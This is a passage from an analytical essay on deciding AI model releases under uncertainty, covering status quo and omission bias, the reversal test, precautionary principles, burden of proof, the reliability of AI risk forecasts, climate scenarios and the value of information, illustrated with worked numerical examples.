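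Samuelson and Zeckhauser combined the results and estimated that if two options would each get half the votes in a neutral choice, making one the default would raise its share to 59%. Unpopular options gained the most. An option that only 9% would choose from a neutral list of four could get about 25% as the default.

Students also stuck to defaults they had created themselves. In one experiment they leased aircraft for an airline in each of two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. Of 23 students who saw a bad economic forecast in the first year, 43% chose the larger fleet. Of 28 who saw a good forecast first and a bad one second, 57% chose the larger fleet in the second year. The groups were small, but a company that fixes its launch plans while early test results look good could easily keep them when later results look worse.

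A larger, more recent test supports most of this. In a preregistered study, *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. They found strong evidence of the bias in the questions about the road-safety budget, investments and a choice of college jobs, but little in the one about a new car's colour. They suggest that changing the colour seemed free and certain to work, whereas people could imagine hidden costs and unpleasant surprises in the other cases. If so, part of what looks like bias may be ordinary caution about change, which would be reasonable in many real decisions about AI.

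Psychologists have separately studied omission bias, a preference for harm from inaction over harm from action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic gave their child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept a vaccine risk of up to 10 in 10,000, but most people set their limit well below 9 in 10,000. They were even more reluctant when they learned that the vaccine endangered a particular risk group and that no test could show whether their child belonged to it, although the overall risk was the same. Learning about a similar risk group for death from the flu had no effect.

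So missing information that nobody could obtain made people reluctant to act, but not reluctant to do nothing. Officials who hear that no test can yet detect a dangerous ability might likewise become more reluctant to take whichever step they see as active, without changing their estimate of p.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether the vaccination studies show an omission bias at all. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for moral judgement and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones.

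Releasing a model is an action by the company but an omission by the government that allows it. If people in both judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, the company will be too slow to release the model and the government too slow to stop it. Commercial pressure probably outweighs this bias in most companies. Public alarm can outweigh it in governments, but less predictably.

### The reversal test

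In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check whether a preference for the status quo is a bias. Their example was people who oppose using genetic engineering to raise human intelligence because they expect bad consequences. Most of these people would also expect bad consequences from lowering it, so they must think that the present level is better than the levels on either side. Few values of any quantity have that property, and it would be a coincidence if the present one did. Unless the opponents can explain why it does, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

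Suppose a company has planned six weeks of testing for a new model and an adviser proposes twelve. The launch team says the delay would do more harm than good. To apply the test, the adviser asks whether the team would rather have three weeks. If not, the team has to explain why six weeks is better than both three and twelve. A good answer might be that a laboratory trial takes six weeks and further tests would add little. If the company chose six weeks to fit the date of a trade fair, that doesn't show that six weeks is the right amount of testing.

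A team that would welcome three weeks passes the test, and so would a team that wanted no testing at all. Passing removes one suspicion about the team's motives but does not show that its view is right.

Bostrom and Ord added a second version of their test for people who defend the present level of intelligence because of the disadvantages of changing it. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and that a permanent therapy can offset the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even if there had been no poison.

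In the company's case, suppose a fault destroys three weeks of test results and the team postpones the launch by three weeks to replace them. Engineers then recover the lost results, so the company will have nine weeks of results by the new date. If the team wants to keep that date, it should explain why it opposed extra testing before the fault. If it wants to return to the original date, its preference for six weeks is at least consistent.

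The team could also reply that moving an announced date twice would be worse than keeping either date. Bostrom and Ord accept that such transition costs can justify keeping an arrangement that nobody would choose from scratch, such as American units of measurement. Settled expectations can also be a reason to keep a date. Customers may have built their own products around the launch, and people will be less willing to rely on a company's dates if it often moves them. The team could also argue that a change risks a large loss for a small gain, but that requires a view of what the company could learn from the delay.

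The test is less informative about large changes, because a wide interval between the current and proposed values is more likely to contain the best one. It would be more informative about a proposed two-week delay than a year-long one. It also needs a quantity that can go up or down, such as the length of testing or the number of early users. Publishing a model for anyone to download is a single step with no obvious opposite. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test has a narrower useful range than Bostrom and Ord recognised, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof.

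### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles guide how governments respond to possible harms that science has not yet established. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". The 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even when cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version also covers damage that is neither serious nor irreversible.

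Under the weak version, a government could not refuse to require stronger safeguards merely because the tests were inconclusive, but it would still have to decide whether the safeguards were cost-effective. In the worked example, they are worth their cost only if p is above 1.1%. The strong version avoids that calculation by requiring precautions until the developer has shown that her model is safe.

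The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that regulation and inaction both create risks to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both. Holding back a model that could speed up medical research may lead to avoidable deaths, and nobody can prove that it won't. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains and tend to assume that nature is benign. He does not object to spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster.

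In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, replies that Sunstein misreads the principle. Sachs treats it mainly as a rule about who must supply the evidence. Companies must investigate the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed, but they need not eliminate all risk, and regulators can still consider trade-offs. This avoids the paralysis, because a drug company must show that its drug is safe, while nobody has to show that doing without the drug is safe. But it treats the absence of the product as the default, an assumption Sunstein wants defenders of the principle to justify.

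The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has a different reply, which limits the principle to cases where Wald's worst-case rule is reasonable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he sets four conditions:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
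- Those outcomes are realistic threats.

A release that might help someone start a pandemic could meet the first and third conditions. The second is the most doubtful, since people waiting for a medical treatment care a lot about gains. The fourth requires evidence that the threat is credible, so a developer who refuses to say anything about likelihood would struggle to apply it. Gardiner's version therefore avoids Sunstein's objection but covers only some releases, and people will disagree about which.

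### The default and the burden of proof in AI

In most countries a company can release a general-purpose AI model without anyone's prior approval, so the legal default is release. New medicines usually have the opposite default, because companies can't sell them until a regulator approves them. A developer's own policy may set a different default from the law, for instance by forbidding release until the model has passed certain tests. If "default" instead means the present state of the world, the default is that nobody outside the company has the model.

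Bewley's rule can give a different answer for each of these defaults, and it doesn't help in choosing between them. Whoever sets the default may therefore determine the decision, and needs to justify the choice of default on other grounds.

The choice also determines who has the burden of proof. Those who want stronger safeguards must show that the whole range for p is above 1.1% if the burden is theirs, and the developer must show that it is all below that figure if the burden is hers. A range of 0.1% to 5% meets neither requirement, so whichever side has the burden loses. A range of 2% to 20% justifies the safeguards whoever has the burden.

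One reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI deployment is liberty. People normally don't need permission to publish or sell something, and a government that wants to stop them should have to say why. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on similar grounds to policies that rest on disputed forecasts of AI risk. Restrictions also deprive people of benefits, which is easy to miss because those people may never learn that a model would have helped them. Requiring proof of safety could amount to a permanent ban, since no set of tests can show that a model lacks every dangerous ability.

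The main reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that other people bear much of the risk. Someone who catches an engineered disease has not agreed to the release and may never have used the model, and compensation cannot undo a death. The developer also has the model, the test results and most of the expected profit. If others must prove danger, she gains by testing less, as she would under a permissive decision rule. Sachs makes much the same point about chemicals and other products.

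Neither set of reasons supports putting the burden of proof on the same side for every decision. When the choice is between an ordinary release and stronger safeguards, and p is between 0.1% and 5%, the worst-case regret is 35 if the burden is on those who want safeguards and 9.1 if it is on the developer. That supports requiring the developer to justify an ordinary release. When the choice is between stronger safeguards and holding back, and p is between 5% and 50%, the corresponding figures are 20 and 25, as given earlier, so neither placement of the burden is much better than the other. The case for putting the burden on the developer is also stronger if she could not withdraw the model after releasing it.

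The objection about permanent bans is a good reason to choose a standard that developers can meet. A regulator could ask the developer to show that p is below a stated level, rather than to prove that the model is safe. To meet that standard, she would have to give at least an upper limit for p.

### When rivals proceed

Holding a model back keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation only if nobody else releases a similar model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will soon release one with the same abilities and only ordinary safeguards. Suppose also that criminals will use whichever model is easier to misuse, and that having both would add nothing to the harm. The developer's expected losses become:

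- Ordinary release: 1000p
- Stronger safeguards: 10 + 100p + 0.5 × 900p = 10 + 550p
- Holding back: 40 + 0.5 × 1000p = 40 + 500p

Both break-even probabilities double, from 1.1% to about 2.2% for stronger safeguards and from 30% to 60% for holding back. If the rival were certain to release its model, the developer's restraint would prevent no harm, and the ordinary release would be best at every p.

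Developers who make this argument often leave out the benefits of the rival's model. If that model would do the same good, the public's expected loss from going without the developer's model is 20 instead of 40. With the cost of safeguards still at 10, holding back becomes the best option at 20% instead of 30%. The developer would still lose the sales, so the argument from competition may be much stronger for its shareholders than for everyone else.

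The rival can make the same argument. If each company releases its model because it expects the other to, both models come out, even if both companies would have preferred that neither be released. A law or agreement covering both could change that expectation, but one company's restraint may not.

The argument also depends on a forecast. A developer who says that nobody can estimate p, but that her rivals will release a similar model anyway, is assigning a high probability to their release. She may have better evidence about her rivals' plans than about her own model's abilities, but her critics need to know that probability to check whether it justifies releasing her model.

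## The case for keeping AI risk probabilities out of public policy

A regulator who asks a developer to show that p is below a stated level assumes that she can defend a number to people who doubt it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, deny that anyone can do this for a much larger question, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't mind people forming such estimates or publishing them, but they want governments to stop acting on them. Their argument has six steps:

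1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject.
2. A probability can provide such a reason only if the forecaster can justify it from past cases, from a reliable theory or from her own record.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory of AI development is reliable enough to calculate the odds.
5. Nobody can measure how good a forecaster is at judging such rare events.
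6. Governments should therefore not limit people's freedom on the strength of such a probability.

Supporters of this position mainly cite the example of a ban on companies releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. They argue that people who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a risk that nobody can demonstrate to them.

### Past cases, theories and hunches

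Knight's fire insurer calculates risk from the records of similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even unusual political events can have usable reference classes. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

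Even plentiful data may not make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more. Over that range, a very slight downward curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

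A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because asteroid impacts are purely physical, whereas the danger from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

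Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

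The participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money by succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read their written explanations and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative models.

The wording of a question can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, titotal reports, which is 600,000 times smaller. Because the follow-up changed the format and added examples, it is unclear which change mattered, and experts may be harder to sway. But a government could hardly justify a law by citing either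 of these medians.

The gap between the experts' medians matters for some policies but not others. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1000 and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy itself causes a loss of 1, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%, so the median AI expert should support it and the median superforecaster should not. If it causes a loss of 0.1, the break-even probability is 0.1% and both should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that neither median deserves that much trust. They also worry that the stakes make such calculations too powerful. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. At 0.01% the expected loss is still 800,000 lives, so even a much lower estimate would justify a good deal of spending.

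### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her estimate of extinction risk. Skill at predicting elections would not make someone credible about an alien landing, they say, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction. They add that a habit of exaggerating small risks would barely show in a forecaster's record.

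They support this last point with a calculation about two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two forecasters predict different sets of events, and each receives a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

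G's minimum, e, is 0.01. Only a share e of the events have probabilities low enough for the minimum to matter, and on those events F's average advantage is roughly proportional to e. Over all events, F's average advantage is therefore of the order of e², or 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. Because the effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, it takes about 1/e⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to be 95% sure that F will score better. Under the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

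These figures depend heavily on the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, luck would affect both almost equally, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. If all the questions also concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Large overestimates take even fewer forecasts to detect. If a forecaster gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and her forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of small risks undetectable. But nobody has 300 independent extinction risks to forecast, and a forecaster's record on lesser disasters might not show how well she forecasts extinction.

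Opponents of using these probabilities in policy also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and some use a high estimate to show commitment to the cause. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, because anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%. She gets her best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure.

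This last effect is not a bias if she wants to minimise expected loss. With a loss of 1000, the two possible risks give expected losses of 0.001 and 10. Their average is about 5, the same expected loss as a risk of 0.5% would give, so the average is the right number for the decision. Some readers may mistake it for her view of the most likely risk, which is a reason to publish the two possibilities alongside it.

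Some inflated estimates are simply mistakes. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because being 99% sure that it won't happen sounds arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Mistakes can also make estimates too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages, ignoring how much success at one stage raised the chance of success at the next. Forecasters who break AI risk into a chain of steps can make the same error. Narayanan and Kapoor leave underestimates aside, partly because they think the burden of evidence falls on those who call for restrictions.

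### What the argument leaves room for

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI risk may be useful to companies, so the developer in the worked example could use p in her own decision. They object only to using such forecasts in public policy, where the state has to justify itself to everyone. This distinction is hard to maintain for a dangerous model, because people outside the company bear much of the risk and have no more chance to reject its reasoning than they would the reasoning behind a law.

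Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests or effects on the economy. These can be checked within a few years, so forecasters can build a track record. But it is hard to choose milestones that matter for policy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that figure because the question defines parity as performance on graduate examinations, but for the same reason they think it has little relevance to policy.

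They add that forecasters should explain their evidence and methods, as the tournament's participants did. They tell governments to ignore surveys that only publish the average of researchers' numbers. They say governments should adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", instead of restricting AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor's condition is stricter than it looks, because it tests a policy only at the lowest probability in the range, whereas RAND's method tests it across the whole range. In the worked example, stronger safeguards cost 10 if the model is harmless, so they fail the condition even if p could be as high as 20%. They would pass only if they had some other benefit worth more than 10, such as preventing ordinary fraud.

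### Replies to the argument

Critics reply that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. They can consistently claim this while holding that nobody can estimate that risk, because a person can have evidence that a policy would raise a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But the claim needs such evidence, which they leave to a later essay. Taking probability estimates out of the debate removes one argument for restrictions but doesn't provide an argument against them.

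A government could also justify a restriction without a probability estimate. It might require companies to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, because several companies could not rule this out. Citizens can examine and dispute that reason. The principle that the state needs reasons nobody could reasonably reject is also hard to apply to restrictions but not to inaction. People exposed to the danger could reject a policy of leaving AI alone if it rests on the disputed belief that the danger is negligible. Someone might reply that restrictions always need more justification than inaction, but that is a view about the burden of proof, and the unreliability of forecasts does not establish it.

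Another reply is that words conceal disagreements that numbers would reveal. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Officials who hear that the risk from a new model is "low" or "negligible" likewise cannot tell what probability the assessors had in mind, or whether they agreed on one.

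Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which bewildered experts. The example can equally support using numbers, since without the 15% nobody would have found out that she and the experts meant such different things by optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the figure to explain their disagreement with her, saying that 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

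Numerical estimates also let people check who was right, which vague ranges and phrases do not. This is a weak argument for estimating the probability of extinction, since nobody will ever score those estimates, but a much better one for forecasting the milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor accept, where forecasters now have a track record.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts from 2022 with the answers to the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, most of them early in careers in AI and worried about its dangers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known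 as LEAP, that regularly asks hundreds of experts for forecasts, most of which fall well short of what the leaders of AI companies have predicted.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, went further than almost any of these, describing AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

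| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Experts in 2022: the same | 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| 2025 survey: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
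| 2025 survey: score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 2025 survey: score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |

The tournament included three other AI tests with known results. Over all four, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%, so the superforecasters did worse on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This is some evidence against the advice of Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that anyone who does use estimates of AI risk should prefer the superforecasters' figures to those of the AI experts because forecasting experts usually do better. The four AI results are not independent, though, because language models improved faster than people expected and this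 affected all of them.

The same scoring gives some support to combining forecasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt will help. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But combining forecasts can't remove an error that most forecasters share, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

Forecasts about mathematics were among the least accurate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*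 (2026) describes the solution as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, which fits the question the panel answered. This result alone does not refute a 10% forecast. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was much further off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem.

Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, reports that survey in a review of 18 months of forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that mostly only company leaders overestimated it. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd himself forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by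 the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 since the previous summer, and superforecasters had raised theirs more.

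Some people expected too much. Dario Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% forecast by Aidan McLau that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which was about nine months too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario was one of the most aggressive in circulation, yet its error of about a quarter compares well with the errors of most forecasts that were too slow.

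Anthropic's best-known prediction is still unresolved. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, proposes counting the prediction as failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems clearly can't automate AI research, or the remote work at most scientific companies, or most office jobs that people can do remotely. It puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 6%.

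Anthropic did better than most companies by naming a date for its prediction, but it gave no probability, so nobody can score its forecast fairly. One author had to guess the probability and settled on about 50%, because some of the company's statements suggested more than 50% and others perhaps 25%. If the prediction fails, a forecast of 6% will have a Brier score of 0.0036 and a forecast of 50% will have a score of 0.25, where lower is better. If it succeeds, the scores will be about 0.88 and 0.25.

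The case for 6% rested partly on a trend that would have AI completing 3-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The model that overlapped with the panel's survey reached that level in May. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) acknowledges underestimating how long a task AI could manage when the results are easy to check, and now predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, reversing an earlier prediction that it would be slower. This doesn't mean Anthropic will turn out to be right, but it shows that people who were right to doubt the boldest predictions could still underestimate the pace of progress.

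Forecasters in the 2025 survey estimated something close to the developer's p: the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during the year. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training. Yet three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI surpassing humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. The question was partly about how a company would label its own models, and it isn't very surprising when an event with a 30% forecast happens. Still, a group that was very worried about AI in general was slow to anticipate this particular danger.

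Forecasters' errors, then, have mostly been to expect AI milestones later than they arrived, which matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal. A government that ignored extinction estimates and prepared for milestones by the dates forecasters expected would often have prepared too late. But this record does not resolve the dispute about extinction. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so neither side can claim that better forecasters agree with it.

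### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan with scenarios. A government that also took Narayanan and Kapoor's advice might publish those scenarios without probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did this in 2000 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report contained 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on different assumptions about population, technology and economic growth. The IPCC declined to say that any was more likely than another.

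A year later, the IPCC used these scenarios to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), a commentary in *Nature*. He argued that officials had to decide how much to spend on avoiding the worst outcomes and could not do so without knowing how likely those outcomes were. If experts gave no probabilities, he added, people who knew less would make up their own.

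Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on what societies choose to do, so putting numbers on those choices would pass off opinion as expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor make nearly the same complaint about AI.

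About ten years later, researchers replaced the scenarios with a new set, again without probabilities. The most extreme, RCP8.5, combined very high use of fossil fuels with no new climate policy. Its designers placed it near the top of the range of published projections, but many later studies called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without further action. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), noting that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to nearly 5 degrees of warming, while existing policies pointed to about 3. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

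Schneider had predicted this fairly well. Users wanted to know what to expect, and without a probability they took the label as an answer. They had some excuse, since the scenario's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real figure, as Christopher Schwalm and colleagues found in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). Extreme scenarios also make the effects of warming easier to detect in a computer model, so some researchers would have used this one whatever its probability.

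Experts may also have been unable to give good probabilities in 2001. Future emissions depend partly on the cost of clean technology. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Grübler and Nakicenovic had good reason to distrust precise figures over a much longer period.

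A rough judgement would have prevented most of the confusion. The designers could have called RCP8.5 an unlikely upper case unless coal use grew several times over, which requires no percentage and gives readers something to check. *AI 2027* carries a similar risk of misreading. As Todd points out, it described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Someone who took its dates as the median would plan for events to come sooner than the authors expected. A government that publishes AI scenarios without probabilities could avoid this by saying which it considers extreme and what would have to happen for each to come true.

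## When waiting for evidence is worth its cost

A government that has published its scenarios, with or without probabilities, can still put off any decision until it knows more. Bengio and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt, and then be stuck with, measures that achieve nothing or make things worse, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm that an earlier rule might have prevented.

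Which mistake is worse depends on whether the evidence could change anyone's decision and how much would be lost by waiting for it. A developer can calculate much of this for a single release, even if she has only a range for p.

### The value of information

Decision theorists compare the expected loss of choosing now with the expected loss of choosing after the evidence arrives. The difference is the value of the information. The statistician I. J. Good (1967), in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, proved that this value is never negative under the following conditions:

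- The person has a single probability for each possibility and picks the option with the lowest expected loss.
- She will update those probabilities on the result in the standard way, and knows that she will.
- The evidence costs nothing, and getting it neither removes an option nor changes the losses.

The proof is short. Whatever the result, she can still choose the option she would have chosen without it, so looking can't raise her expected loss. If r stands for a possible result and a for an option, then:

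Σ P(r) × min L(a | r) ≤ min Σ P(r) × L(a | r)

The left side is her expected loss if she picks the best option after each result, and the right side is her expected loss if she has to pick one option in advance. The two are equal if the same option is best after every result, so evidence that could not change her choice has no value for that decision.

A developer who delays a launch doesn't meet the third condition, because waiting costs her something. If she has only a range for p, she doesn't meet the first either, and the theorem can then fail, as it did for the cautious onlooker who would have paid not to see the painted coin. But she can still work out whether a test is worth the wait at each p in her range, and sometimes the answer is the same for all of them.

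### Setting a deadline without a point estimate

Suppose the probability p that the model has the dangerous ability is between 5% and 50%, and a test would show for certain whether it does. If the model is harmless, the developer will choose the ordinary release and lose nothing. If it is dangerous, she will hold it back and lose 40. Her expected loss with the test is therefore 40p.

| p | Best option without the test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Saving |
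|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stronger safeguards | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 15% | Stronger safeguards | 25 | 6 | 19 |
| 30% | Stronger safeguards or holding back | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 50% | Holding back | 40 | 20 | 20 |

When p is at most 30%, the saving is (10 + 100p) − 40p, or 10 + 60p. When p is higher, the saving is 40 − 40p. The saving is greatest at the break-even probability of 30%, where she is least sure which option to choose.

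Now suppose that each week of delay adds 5 to whatever she loses by her final choice. (This slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because if she ends up holding the model back, the 40 already includes some of it.) A two-week test adds 10, less than the smallest saving of 13, so it is worth running at every p in her range. A six-week test adds 30, more than the largest saving of 28, so it isn't worth running at any p. She needs to know more about p only if the test takes between about 2.6 and 5.6 weeks. For example, a four-week test is worth running if p is between about 17% and 50%.

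So being unable to estimate p is a poor reason for refusing to set a deadline. The developer could announce that she will wait two weeks but not six, and defend both choices to people whose estimates of p fall anywhere within the range.

### Imperfect tests

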